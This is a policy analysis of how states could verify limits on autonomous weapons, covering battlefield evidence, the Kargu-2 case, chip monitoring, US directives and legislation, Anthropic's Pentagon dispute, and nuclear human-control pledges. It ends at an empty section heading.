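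That evidence comes close to proof for the defenders, but convincing anyone else is harder. The defenders would have to reveal where their launchers were and how well their jammers work, and the attacker could still claim that a relay drone or a satellite link got through.

A third sign is a unit that attacks more targets at once than its operators could have approved. If 200 drones hit 200 vehicles within a minute and the unit has ten operators, each operator had 3 seconds per target, unless they approved the targets over several hours and then released all the drones together. Armies also have lawful reasons to want one person to handle many drones. OECD's *Pentagon Partners with Ukrainian Firm for AI-Driven Drone Swarm Technology* (2026) describes an American project with that aim. Outsiders seldom know how many operators a unit has, since consoles can be far from the front.

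All three signs appear only once an attack has begun, and analysts may then need days or weeks to rule out the innocent explanations.

A sign of cheating is weaker evidence if a compliant force would often produce it too. Suppose a government thinks there is a 10% chance that its rival has dropped the limit, or odds of 1 to 9. A sign that is twice as likely from a cheater raises the odds to 2 to 9, or 18%. A sign that is 20 times as likely raises them to 20 to 9, or 69%. Three independent signs of the weaker kind would raise them to 8 to 9, or 47%. But a fast attack, an attack under jamming and many simultaneous hits aren't independent signs, because an early lock-on can explain all three. Seeing all of them may therefore add little to seeing one.

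### Captured weapons

Investigators can take a captured drone apart. The most useful finding in Zaporizhzhia was the missing antenna. Russia could still argue that a person had chosen the location before launch and that the recognition software only helped with the final approach.

A more careful cheater would leave the antenna on, so the wreck would look like a compliant drone's. *Libya’s UAV Strike Should Galvanize Efforts to Do Something About Autonomous Weapons*, from the United Nations' disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), warns that even examining a weapon's insides won't always show what it can do.

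If the memory survives, investigators can look for the last command the drone received and for code that lets a detection trigger a dive. The neural network is less informative. Fujimoto and Benz note that methods for reverse-engineering such networks are too immature to provide evidence that all experts would accept as conclusive. Test images can show what the network recognises, but the ordinary software around it determines whether recognition alone starts an attack. If the drone is intact, its captors could run the same trials as inspectors.

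The software in the Zaporizhzhia case was not encrypted, but a state trying to hide a violation could easily encrypt its software. The captor is also usually at war with the accused state, which can say that the captor planted or altered the evidence. A neutral laboratory would help, provided someone could show that the drone had not been altered on its way there.

A state can normally capture a rival's weapons only after fighting has begun. It might obtain an exported drone from a third country in peacetime, but the exported version may run different software.

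### The Kargu-2 in Libya

The best-known dispute over such evidence concerns the Kargu-2, a small Turkish quadcopter that dives at its target and explodes. It has a manual mode and an autonomous mode. On 27 March 2020, Libya's UN-recognised government, with Turkish support, announced an offensive against the forces of Khalifa Haftar, who controlled much of the country's east.

The UN Panel of Experts on Libya (2021), which monitored the arms embargo, wrote that combat drones or "lethal autonomous weapons systems such as the STM Kargu-2" had hunted down Haftar's convoys and retreating troops. It added that the operators had programmed the autonomous weapons to attack without needing a data link, a capability it called "fire, forget and find".

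The word "or" in the panel's text leaves open which weapons attacked whom. Lieber Institute's *The Kargu-2 Autonomous Attack Drone* (2021) notes that the panel did not say for certain that autonomous weapons had killed anyone. For the Kargu-2, the paragraph refers readers only to an annex containing an infographic, and it cites no flight log, recorded signal or witness for the claim about programming. Many readers still took the text as the first confirmed use of a killer robot. Stop Killer Robots, which campaigns for a ban, treated autonomous use as established in its *Response to report of killer robots in Libya*.

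*Libya, The Use of Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*, a teaching case by Rešlová published by the International Committee of the Red Cross, reprints the experts' disagreement over whether the Kargu-2 was used autonomously. The drone researcher Zachary Kallenborn thought the panel had "heavily" implied that it was. Jack McDonald of King's College London accepted that the Kargu-2 could work that way but said we don't necessarily know if it did. He also noted that long-range missiles and howitzers had been used in the same fighting, which made it harder to attribute casualties to any one weapon. According to Middle East Eye's *AI drone may have 'hunted down' and killed soldiers in Libya*, Ulrike Franke of the European Council on Foreign Relations asked whether there had been any casualties and saw little difference between the Kargu-2 and loitering munitions already in use.

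Kallenborn and McDonald agreed on more than the headlines suggested. In George Mason University's *Autonomous weapons aren't science fiction* (2021), Kallenborn said that the weapon could attack people autonomously but that nobody knew whether it had. The only open question was whether an operator had chosen the autonomous mode, which outside observers could not see.

Turkish military sources told Al-Monitor that the drones had flown to the area autonomously and that operators on the ground had then decided on each strike (*Turkish drone sets off international buzz over 'killer robots'*, 2021). EurAsian Times reports that the chief executive of STM, the manufacturer, also insisted that an operator presses a button. In TurDef's *Demir Denies UN Report*, the Turkish defence official Ismail Demir conceded that Turkey could field the autonomous capability but denied that its forces attacked targets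 they had not fully identified.

These denials may be true, but they came from people with a strong interest in the answer, and STM itself advertises a mode that needs no data link. UNIDIR considers a contractor's boasts about AI roughly as credible as a malign actor's assurance that a human is always in the loop. The panel's evidence supports the claim that weapons with an autonomous mode were in Libya, but it is too thin to establish that anyone used that mode.

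The accusation also came late. The panel listed the Kargu-2 as identified on 27 May 2020, two months after the offensive began. Its report is dated 8 March 2021, and the press began covering the story almost three months after that.

The same panel was much better at proving that states had broken the arms embargo. The cargo ship *Bana* switched off its tracking signal for three days on a stretch that should have taken less than 13 hours. On its next voyage, a fuel receipt placed it in Tripoli, and three of its crew later testified that it had carried tanks and trucks with rocket launchers. The panel also counted at least 505 Russian military cargo flights to Libya in 2020, and documented pilots' requests to fly lower because their aircraft were heavy. Smugglers have to move tonnes of metal past ports, satellites and air traffic controllers, but switching a drone to autonomous mode involves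 no shipment that outsiders could track.

### Preparations and insiders

Rivals can study purchases, tests and training before a war. According to a news digest by Shane, Georgetown University researchers analysed thousands of Chinese military procurement requests and found broad experimentation with drone swarms and autonomous decision-making systems. The American government sometimes advertises such work. Transformer's *What you need to know about autonomous weapons* reports a $100 million Pentagon prize for "voice-controlled, autonomous drone swarming technology".

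These records show what a military wants, but a swarm can comply with the limit if people choose its targets. The records are also incomplete. Drone Wars UK's *Killing By Code* lists British military AI programmes and says there are almost certainly classified ones too. A large order for attack drones with neither a radio receiver nor a cable would be more suspicious, though a state could say it meant them for fixed targets that officers approve before launch.

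Satellites can photograph a test range, and receivers nearby may pick up control signals. If drones repeatedly found moving dummy vehicles with no control signals present, that would be strong evidence of autonomous capability, perhaps years before a war. But it would not prove a violation, because the limit allows a state to test such a drone on dummies, for instance to learn how to defend against one.

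Written doctrine is weak evidence. The US Navy kept its old submarine rules in print for more than two years after it stopped obeying them. Training is harder to fake, because an army has to practise the way it intends to fight. A brigade exercise with thousands of drones and hardly any officers to approve targets would be a serious warning. It might come months before a breakout, though a state could say the exercise was about flying drones and left out approvals for simplicity.

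An intercepted order to switch drones to automatic mode would be close to proof, but it would probably be intercepted only hours before an attack or decrypted long after one. Publishing it would warn the accused state to change its codes, and that state could call it a forgery. Radio silence is easier to detect but ambiguous, because drones controlled by cable or sent to fixed targets don't transmit either.

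Insiders can reveal whether anyone approved the strikes, which none of these sources can show. The UN's *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) lists whistleblower protections among the ways to check AI developers, since employees can attest to whether their employers' claims are true. The chance of a leak depends on how many people know the secret. Suppose each person who knows has a 0.2% chance of revealing it in a given year, independently of the others. The chance that at least one person reveals it that year is then about 10% if 50 engineers know and about 86% if 1,000 people do. A small team could write the software in secret, but crews across the army would learn about it once they started using it, so a leak becomes much more likely when the violation begins.

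The assumed 0.2% is probably too high for a police state at war. A disgruntled soldier could also invent a story, and the accused government would say the testimony was invented. Outside pressure can help, as it did in the Libyan case, when the crew of the *Bana* testified after Italy seized the ship and arrested its captain.

### Monitoring AI chips and data centres

Proposals to verify international agreements on AI mostly focus on hardware. *Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence* (2023) explains that software spreads easily and is hard to monitor. Advanced chips are easier to track because few companies make them. According to the UN's paper, the Taiwanese company TSMC makes about 90% of them.

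*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) is the most detailed draft treaty. It proposes a coalition, led by the United States and China, to stop anyone from building AI much smarter than people until it is safe to do so. The agreement would ban training runs that use more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations in total. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need approval and monitoring, and smaller runs would need neither.

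To enforce this, the coalition would find existing AI chips, track new ones from the factory and monitor how their owners use them. Nobody could keep more than 16 of Nvidia's H100 data-centre chips, or the equivalent in other chips, outside a monitored site. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025.

Plan A, a scenario published by the AI Futures Project in July 2026, uses similar methods for a different purpose. In it, the United States and China agree to delay superintelligence until 2040. The AI Futures Project calls the scenario a recommendation rather than a prediction. According to *Introducing Plan A* (Alexander, 2026), the two governments would verify the deal by jointly controlling the supply of new chips, locating the existing ones, and moving nearly all of them to licensed data centres called "whitesites". Each side could send auditors to the other's whitesites, where monitoring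 equipment would check what the chips were doing. Alexander, who contributed some of the scenario's text, says this equipment would take one or two years to develop.

The planners expect to locate 98.5% of existing chips and assume that a cheating government would hide the rest and use them to train the most dangerous military AI it could. They estimate that such a project would take more than a decade to produce a decisive advantage. But *Additional research for Plan A* reports that team members had different intuitions about covert projects and that substantial uncertainty remains.

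In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) report that 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips can be traced to their owners through public sources. They think further work could trace many of the others and leave on the order of a million, or about 5%, unaccounted for. This is a reason for caution about Plan A's figure for hidden chips, which is 1.5%, or about 300,000 chips. Plan A's planners can hope for a figure below 5% because they assume that both governments cooperate and use the manufacturers' customer records.

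Smaller hidden data centres are much harder to find. A data centre with 10,000 H100s draws about 10 megawatts and needs cooling equipment that looks out of place on a building of its size. One with 1,000 has chillers like those of a hospital or hotel, and one with 100 fits in a 12-metre container with nothing distinctive outside. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that satellites and other methods can find most sites with at least 10,000 H100s if nobody is hiding them. If a state is actively hiding them, even sites with 10,000 to 100,000 could go undetected. The 10,000 figure rests on a single open-source analysis, so intelligence agencies may do better.

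Scher and Thiergart (2025), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, recommend tracking chips instead of relying on finding rogue data centres. Harack and colleagues (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, are fairly optimistic about declared sites. They think states could verify rules on data-centre AI within a few years if they made a serious effort.

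### Why chip monitoring would miss a drone

These schemes could show that a state was training a very large model, and perhaps what kind. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* defines large-scale use as thousands of chips running for several months. A model that recognises vehicles needs far less. Suppose engineers train one on 800,000 images, about as many as the South Korean missile maker advertises, and go through the set 100 times. If each image takes 100 billion operations each time, the total is

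800,000 × 100 × 10¹¹ = 8 × 10¹⁸ operations.

That is 1/1,250 of the level at which Scher and colleagues would begin monitoring and 1/125,000 of the level they would ban. An H100 sustaining 2 × 10¹⁴ operations per second would finish in about 11 hours. The 16 chips that anyone could keep unmonitored would take about 42 minutes if they shared the work perfectly. The real figures depend on the model, but even a hundredfold error would leave the run below the monitoring threshold.

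Running the model takes even less hardware than training it, and the Zaporizhzhia drones do it on cheap minicomputers. Koopmanschap and Barten consider only specialised AI accelerators, not consumer graphics chips or ordinary processors. Alexander accepts that deals like Plan A become impossible once a dangerous AI can be trained on hardware that a university might own, which is already true of the recognition software in a drone.

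An advisory-only limit allows a state to train the recognition model, so even a complete record of every training run would not show whether the state was keeping the limit. *There is no need for mutually trusted chips* argues that broad measures such as total training operations are too coarse to verify compliance even with rules on large-scale AI.

Data-centre monitoring would be more useful if a large model in a command centre assigned targets to thousands of drones. Auditors might then see whether the model's orders went to an officer's console or straight to the weapons. But a military would probably demand an exemption for such a site, and a much smaller program on ordinary computers might do the same job.

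### When the evidence would arrive

The table sorts violations by when outsiders could expect good evidence of them. These timings are judgments. The first row concerns a separate agreement on training.

| Violation | Best outside evidence | When it would arrive |
|---|---|---|
| Secretly training a very large model | Missing chips, power use, cooling equipment | In peacetime, unless the state hides the site well |
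| Attacking with drones that cannot receive orders | Wreckage without an antenna or cable | In war, though purchases might give earlier warning |
| Hunting mobile launchers under jamming | The launcher's movements compared with the time the link failed | In war, after the first attacks |
| Fighting a whole campaign without approvals | Leaks from crews, many suspicious attacks | In war, though exercises might give months of warning |
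| Occasionally using automatic mode on drones with a working link | An intercepted order or an insider | Long afterwards, perhaps never |
| Having software or inattentive officers approve everything | An insider | Perhaps never |

Violations of the advisory-only limit would not be clearly visible in peacetime, because no one has yet used force. Outsiders can see only preparations, which the limit allows. A rival could therefore usually respond only once attacks had begun, and would have to decide whether to retaliate while the evidence was still in dispute.

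States could get earlier warning by also banning some preparations, such as trials in which drones hunt moving vehicles without an operator. Satellites and radio receivers have some chance of detecting these trials, at least on open ranges. But such a ban would stop a state from testing its own ability to respond in kind.

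## National rules and company restrictions

A state that wants to know whether its rival will keep people in charge of strikes also has to look at the rival's domestic rules, because evidence gathered from outside the country usually arrives late. These rules can be compared by asking who can change them, how quickly, who would find out, and what consequences would follow for whoever made the change.

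### The Pentagon's directive

Directive 3000.09 requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" but does not require a human in the loop. The Congressional Research Service explains that the phrase refers to broader human involvement in decisions about how, when, where and why to use the weapon, rather than manual control of it. A commander who sends drones to search a valley for tanks may therefore have used enough judgment, even if nobody sees a tank before a drone attacks it. Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) notes that the phrase has lacked a clear definition.

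The directive's main safeguard is review by senior officials. Three of them normally have to approve an autonomous weapon before formal development begins, and three have to approve it again before the military fields it. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff are among the three both times.

Semi-autonomous weapons are exempt from the senior review. So are supervised weapons that defend crewed ships and bases or protect deployed drones, and weapons that use non-lethal means, such as jamming, against equipment. The deputy secretary of defence can also waive the senior review, though not the legal review, in cases of urgent military need, which commanders could claim for almost any request in a war.

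NSPM-11, a June 2026 memorandum, ordered an update to the 2023 text by 3 September. That deadline has passed, but it is unclear whether the Pentagon has finished the revision, so a newer version may already have replaced parts of the 2023 text.

The secretary or deputy secretary can change the directive with a signature. A 2023 law requires the secretary to tell Congress's defence committees within 30 days of any change, and a 2024 law requires yearly reports, until 2029, on the autonomous weapons the Pentagon approves and deploys. A rival might quickly learn of a new directive from the newspapers, but it might never learn of a waiver. The consequences of either would probably be a hostile hearing and some critical letters.

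### The 2027 defence bill

Congress could make these rules harder to change by putting them into law. On 10 June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee finished its draft of the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual law that sets defence policy. According to the Arms Control Association, the draft's section on autonomous weapons largely follows a bill by Democratic senators Jack Reed and Chris Coons, which the Republican majority accepted.

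The draft keeps the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" but adds specific requirements. Operators must receive adequate monitoring data and be able to supervise a system, intervene or stop it, and take manual control through a fail-safe. Each system must keep records of the data and logic it used to select targets. The draft would write the directive's review process into law, and a central repository would collect reports of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses.

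The Pentagon's operational test office would check that systems work in realistic conditions against an enemy that adapts. But the Pentagon's budget request would cut the office's funding by two thirds. The committee also urged the department to "maximize uses" of autonomy and AI.

That call is consistent with the rest of the draft, which regulates autonomous weapons without trying to prevent them. *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure 'ultimate human responsibility'* (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, 2026) describes Senator Mark Kelly's contribution as aiming to keep human authority over lethal force. But supervision and a means of stopping the weapon only put a person on the loop, so a Patriot battery in auto-fire mode could comply.

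Read strictly, the draft might still forbid the most tempting use of autonomy, a drone that hunts mobile launchers under wide-area jamming. Such a drone cannot send monitoring data or receive an order to stop, so it is illegal if supervision must last until the moment of attack. It is legal if the design only has to allow supervision while the link works, but then the rule does not restrict autonomy where limits matter most. A court or a Pentagon lawyer could defend either reading, so Congress should specify which it means.

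The records of target selection would be useful even under the looser reading. Inspectors would need sealed records made from them, and American forces would have to keep the original records even without a treaty.

The draft's fate is less clear. As of mid-October, the full House had passed its bill, but the Senate's version had passed only in committee (Cooper and Burke, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization Act*, 2026). A week later, the Center for American Progress was still urging Congress to include strong guardrails (*Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI*, 2026).

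On 8 December, both chambers released new versions of the FY2027 NDAA that still differed, according to Aviation Week's *NDAA Proposal Authorizes $1.15T Top Line, Differences Remain* (2026). Smith (2026) calls the House committee's text final in *HASC Releases Final FY2027 NDAA*.

It remains unsettled whether the Senate committee's rules on autonomous weapons survived in that text. The first two titles of the U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), which cover procurement and research, include autonomy requirements for uncrewed surface vessels and standards for autonomous weapons that shoot down small drones. Neither title has a section heading for a general rule on human judgment, though a later title could contain one.

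### Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon

A company can also restrict military AI through its terms of sale. Anthropic has supplied its language model Claude to US defence and intelligence agencies since 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon awarded it an agreement worth up to $200 million. The *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California describes what followed, based mainly on facts that neither side disputes.

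Anthropic's terms allowed the Pentagon to use Claude for foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, but always prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop every restriction and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept those two prohibitions. On 9 January 2026 Defense Secretary Hegseth ordered that every contract for AI services include an "any lawful use" clause.

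Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in emails that Claude was not yet reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, where a mistake could be grave. The company also said that AI enables surveillance that existing law was not written to address. Amodei repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

The Pentagon held that no supplier should have a veto over military operations. Under Secretary Emil Michael gave further reasons in a memorandum, which Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Challenge to Pentagon's Supply Chain Risk Label* (2026) summarises from a later court opinion. Michael pointed to Anthropic's ability to alter Claude's guardrails and weights (the numbers that determine how a model behaves). He also wrote that an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor's use of Claude in a sensitive operation abroad, which made him worry that the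 company might make its software stop working. Anthropic suggested that this was a misunderstanding.

At a meeting on 24 February, Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept the new terms. Otherwise the Pentagon would label it a supply chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without restrictions. The threats are hard to reconcile, because the first implies that the company is a danger and the second that it is essential.

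Anthropic refused on 26 February. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth barred defence contractors from doing business with it, even on work unrelated to the military. On 3 March Hegseth formally found the company to be a supply chain risk. Three days later the Pentagon's chief information officer ordered Claude removed within 180 days.

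### The court rulings

Hegseth had designated Anthropic under two different laws, so the company sued in two courts on 9 March. In April, the federal appeals court in Washington refused to suspend the designation. The court weighed financial harm to one company against having judges manage how the Pentagon obtains vital AI "during an active military conflict", according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

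On 27 August, the district court in San Francisco ruled for Anthropic on nearly all its claims. Judge Rita Lin found that the government had unlawfully punished the company for its criticism of the government and had not given it a fair chance to respond first. She noted that the government had dropped its claim that Anthropic had secret access to Claude once the Pentagon was running it. The order set aside one of the two designations. It also blocked Trump's government-wide ban and Hegseth's ban on contractors doing business with the company, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026).

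On 25 September the appeals court upheld the other designation by two votes to one. According to the reasoning quoted in Bot Mutiny, the majority read a 2018 procurement law as covering anyone who can manipulate a product so that it fails to work, whatever their motive. The majority reasoned that even if Anthropic has no remote switch, it shapes Claude's behaviour each time it trains a new version, and the Pentagon needs new versions. It also found that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term rather than for its views.

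Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She read the law as targeting deceptive sabotage, not the open enforcement of agreed restrictions. She warned that Anthropic's successor would have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same label.

The designation that the appeals court upheld remains in force. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling exposes companies to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. The court had not decided by 20 November, when Morse predicted that it would grant the rehearing (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, 2026). Axios expected the government to appeal the San Francisco ruling (*Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist*, 2026).

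Even a complete victory for Anthropic would not restore its ban on autonomous warfare, because the litigation concerns how far the government may go in punishing a company that refuses its terms. Lin wrote that the Pentagon is free to choose its AI supplier, so it could still drop Claude and buy from a company that accepts all lawful uses.

### OpenAI and access through the cloud

OpenAI reached an agreement with the Pentagon on the day Anthropic was blacklisted. Hiebert's *Prospects Have Dimmed for Autonomous Weapons Guardrails* describes how OpenAI's head of national security defended the agreement. The Pentagon may use OpenAI's models only through the cloud, so they run in data centres rather than on "edge" devices such as drones. According to this defence, autonomous weapons need a model at the edge, so nobody can build OpenAI's models into them.

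Cloud-only access would keep OpenAI's models out of one kind of weapon, drones that hunt mobile launchers under jamming, because a drone that loses its link cannot use a model in a data centre. This restriction is also harder to get around than a written promise, since running a model elsewhere requires a copy of its weights.

But a drone does not have to carry the model that chooses its target. Suppose 200 drones send pictures to a data centre, where a language model picks out vehicles and assigns one to each drone. Small programs on board then steer the drones into the vehicles. The model stays in the cloud, but no person has approved an attack. This would work wherever the drones can stay connected to the data centre. To prevent it, the contract would have to require a person to approve the model's output before it reaches the weapon, and someone would have to check that this happens.

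The executive who oversaw OpenAI's robotics team resigned in protest within days of the deal. Luke Barnes, a research scientist at New York University, told Foreign Policy that giving lucrative contracts to the first company willing to cross an ethical line "starts a race to the bottom". Hiebert adds that the dispute has boosted start-ups that want to put AI directly into weapons.

### Whether one supplier's refusal matters

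A company's refusal prevents a use only if the customer cannot get a good enough model elsewhere. Suppose five companies could supply one and each has a 60% chance of refusing, independently of the others. The chance that all five refuse is 0.6⁵, or about 8%. For an even chance of that, each would have to be 87% likely to refuse. The real chance is lower because the companies watch one another. Anthropic says its designation has cost it billions of dollars in lost business, which gives the next company a strong reason to agree.

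Hegseth told Anthropic that the Pentagon had many other suppliers who had never raised such concerns. Elon Musk's xAI now supplies the Pentagon with its Grok model too. Besides, no language-model company could have prevented the Zaporizhzhia strike by refusing a contract, because object recognition does not need a large language model.

A refusal can still cause delay. Anthropic took 18 months to pass the vetting for its top-secret clearance, and the Pentagon allowed itself up to 180 days to remove Claude. According to newspaper reports that Hiebert cites, American forces were using Claude in operations against Iran hours after the blacklisting. A military that depends on one model cannot drop it immediately, though it may find a second supplier to avoid depending on one again.

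The refusal also made the dispute public. If Anthropic had quietly accepted the new clause, few people outside the two organisations might have noticed that the contract no longer banned autonomous warfare.

The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found that Anthropic's restriction on the Pentagon's use of Claude was purely contractual. The company could not enforce it by technical means or directly see how the Pentagon used the model. To learn of a violation, it would have had to rely on a leak, much as a foreign rival would.

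Anthropic's stated reason for its restriction, that AI is not yet reliable enough for autonomous weapons, would not support an indefinite limit. Its managers could also lift the restriction without outside approval. The Pentagon has a fair point that private firms should not decide how a democracy fights its wars, but that is an argument for Congress to decide. Permitting "all lawful uses" sets very few limits when no law requires a person to approve each strike.

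### China, the United Kingdom and Russia

China has said it supports a ban on using fully autonomous lethal weapons, but it defines them narrowly. In a 2018 paper for talks at the United Nations, it listed five features: the weapon is lethal, operates without human control from start to finish, cannot be stopped once started, kills indiscriminately, and learns in ways that exceed human expectations. A drone with an off switch lacks one of these features, so a ban on weapons with all five would leave almost every real system legal.

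Hiebert calls China's position strategically ambiguous and contrasts it with the Chinese military's efforts to automate much of warfare. The Georgetown researchers who studied the military's procurement requests suggest that China's leaders want automation not only for speed but also because they increasingly distrust their own generals. Xi Jinping has purged more than half of the top officers since 2022. Leaders with that distrust may see an officer who can refuse an order as more of a danger than a safeguard.

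The United Kingdom's 2022 policy on military AI opposes weapons that operate without "meaningful and context-appropriate human involvement" throughout their lifecycle. The term "context-appropriate" gives ministers similar freedom to the American wording, though the British policy sounds stricter. Involvement can mean setting a weapon's limits before launch. A House of Lords committee urged the government in 2023 to define autonomous weapons, and the government declined. Ministers can replace the policy without a vote in Parliament, although the press and opposition would probably demand an explanation.

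Russia promises the least, holding that existing international law is sufficient and that each state should decide for itself what form human control takes. At a UN debate in May 2023, a Russian diplomat acknowledged that many delegations put human control first, but said Russia's priorities were "somewhat different".

None of these policies requires a person to approve each attack, so a state could comply with all of them and still violate an advisory-only limit. The British wording is more useful to outsiders than the Chinese wording, mainly because Britain has a parliament and a press that can compare it with what British forces do.

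The table applies the four questions to the main arrangements. The entries are judgments, and the row for the Senate text assumes that it becomes law.

| Rule | Who can change it | How quickly | Who would know | Cost of the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US directive | Secretary or deputy secretary | A day | Congress's defence committees within 30 days | Hearings, criticism |
| Waiver of the senior review | Deputy secretary | A day | A few officials, perhaps Congress later | Very little |
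| Senate text | Congress and the president | Usually months | Everyone | A public vote |
| Company's ban in a contract | The company, or a customer who switches | Days to months | Perhaps only the two parties | Lost sales, or a lost product |
| Cloud-only access | OpenAI and the Pentagon together | As long as a contract change takes | Perhaps only the two parties | Criticism, if it becomes public |
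| British policy | Ministers | Days | Parliament and the press, if ministers publish it | Criticism at home |
| Chinese policy | The Party leadership | Days | Perhaps nobody abroad | Some diplomatic embarrassment |

### Making a reversal harder

A statute is the strongest of these instruments because repealing it takes a majority in both chambers, usually 60 votes in the Senate, and the president's signature. The process usually gives rivals months of warning. But the annual defence bill is well over a thousand pages long and nearly always passes, so a one-paragraph repeal in it could pass unnoticed.

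Waivers are the weak point of most statutes. ARI's proposal to require at least 5 seconds of human decision time would let operational commanders waive the requirement. This makes sense to a commander under attack, but it lets the person most tempted to break the rule suspend it immediately. A stronger version would allow only the president to waive the rule, require a written reason and notice to Congress within 48 hours, and end each waiver after 30 days unless Congress extended it.

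Presidents may also claim that the Constitution gives them, as commander in chief, the final say over tactics. Courts would be reluctant to overrule them in wartime, as the April decision in Anthropic's case suggests. Congress therefore needs measures that take effect before a war starts.

Congress could use a funding condition to forbid the Pentagon to buy any armed drone whose release system works without a signal from an operator's console. The military could not then use such drones in a breakout, because it would not have bought any. The condition would be less useful for drones whose software an engineer could later change to remove the need for that signal, so it would also have to forbid spending on developing and installing such software.

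Officials sometimes break such conditions and face few consequences. In 2014 the Obama administration exchanged five Guantánamo Bay prisoners for an American soldier, Bowe Bergdahl, without giving Congress the 30 days' notice the law required. Congress's auditor, the Government Accountability Office, concluded that the Pentagon had spent money illegally, but prosecutors brought no charges.

Testing can prevent a reversal only if the testers don't depend on the programmes they test. Congress created the Pentagon's operational test office in 1983 to have someone outside each weapons programme judge the results, but the office could examine far fewer systems after a two-thirds cut. Congress could instead tie the office's budget to purchases. Half a percent of the $54.6 billion that the Pentagon requested for autonomous warfare would be $273 million, and the sum would grow as the military bought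 more.

ARI wants certification before the Pentagon awards a contract, because the conditions for human oversight are largely fixed once a system is in the field. Developers would have to document the training data, known failures and suitable uses. That would help, but a certificate covers only one version of the software. If testing takes two months and updates arrive every month, each version will be replaced before its testing is finished. Updates that affect target selection or approval would therefore need a new certificate before installation, a requirement commanders will resist in a war.

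Inspectors general, the internal watchdogs of federal agencies, could check whether officers really review their targets by demanding logs and interviewing crews. But the defence secretary can stop an investigation by the Pentagon's inspector general on national security grounds, though Congress must then be told. The president can also dismiss inspectors general, which makes them a weak check on the president's own orders. In January 2025 Trump removed about 17, including the Pentagon's, without the 30 days' notice the law requires. A judge later found the removals unlawful but did not reinstate them.

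Protected reporting is harder to disable than a safeguard run by one office, because it depends on thousands of people. American law already forbids commanders from punishing service members for lawful reports to Congress or an inspector general. A rule on autonomous weapons could also list events that crews may report, such as an order to approve targets without seeing them or to enable an automatic mode without authority. It would need to give crews a way to submit classified evidence without going through their own commanders.

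Congress would receive these reports, but foreign rivals usually would not, because most would be secret. The government could reassure rivals somewhat by publishing the number of waivers each year and letting the test office confirm the figure. China has no independent legislature, court or auditor that could confirm such a figure, so these measures would make American promises more believable than Chinese ones. Members of Congress may then ask why the United States should bind itself first.

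One answer is a statute that lets the president suspend the limit after certifying that a rival has broken it. The suspension would lapse unless Congress confirmed it within, say, ten days. This would preserve the threat of retaliation. But the president would often have to certify on evidence as disputed as the evidence about the Kargu-2 in Libya, and a Congress frightened by the start of a war would probably confirm the suspension.

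## Nuclear launch decisions as a test case

Rivals have come closest to sharing the narrowest advisory-only limit, which covers only the decision to launch nuclear weapons. Armed forces that accept it give up almost nothing they use day to day. It also suits leaders, few of whom would want a machine that could start a nuclear war without them.

The Arms Control Association's *“Human in the Loop” and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance*, last reviewed in July 2026, collects commitments to human control from the five nuclear powers that the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) recognises: the United States, Russia, China, Britain and France. India and Pakistan have made similar statements, but the list has no entry for Israel or North Korea. Broader rules have much less support. Grantland, Tiwari and colleagues (2026), in *AI Policies for Defense and Security*, report that only 35 of the 85 countries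 at a February 2026 summit on military AI signed the summit's declaration, and that the United States and China did not.

### What the promises cover

In *Principles and responsible practices for Nuclear Weapon States* (2022), a working paper for an NPT conference, France, the United Kingdom and the United States promised to keep humans in control of, and involved in, every step that is critical to "informing and executing" a decision to use nuclear weapons. "Informing" is the most demanding word because it extends the promise to the warnings and assessments that reach a leader. The three governments also promised procedures that give leaders enough time to gather information in a crisis. However, a working paper only states a position and is not legally binding.

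On 16 November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", according to the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024). In the White House's *On the Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan* (2024), Biden's national security adviser said it was the first time the two countries had made this statement. Dawn reported that the official Chinese summary included the same point.

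It is a political statement, though, and it covers less than the 2022 paper because it applies only to the decision, not to the information behind it or the steps that carry it out. A leader could keep this promise while software assessed an incoming attack and machines replaced the missile crews.

Section 1638 of the defence act for fiscal year 2025 makes it US policy that AI "should not compromise" the principle of requiring "positive human actions" to carry out a president's order to use nuclear weapons. A president cannot repeal this alone, but "should not" is weak language for a law, and the principle applies only to carrying out the order, not to the president's decision to give it.

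The Senate Armed Services Committee's June 2026 draft would prohibit using AI for any "decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon". Members of both parties had sought such a ban in 2023. The Arms Control Association notes that the committee left out Senator Gillibrand's proposal to also ban AI from nuclear targeting, so AI could still choose targets and plan strikes. Like the committee's other rules on AI, the ban may not become law.

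### Where the current governments stand

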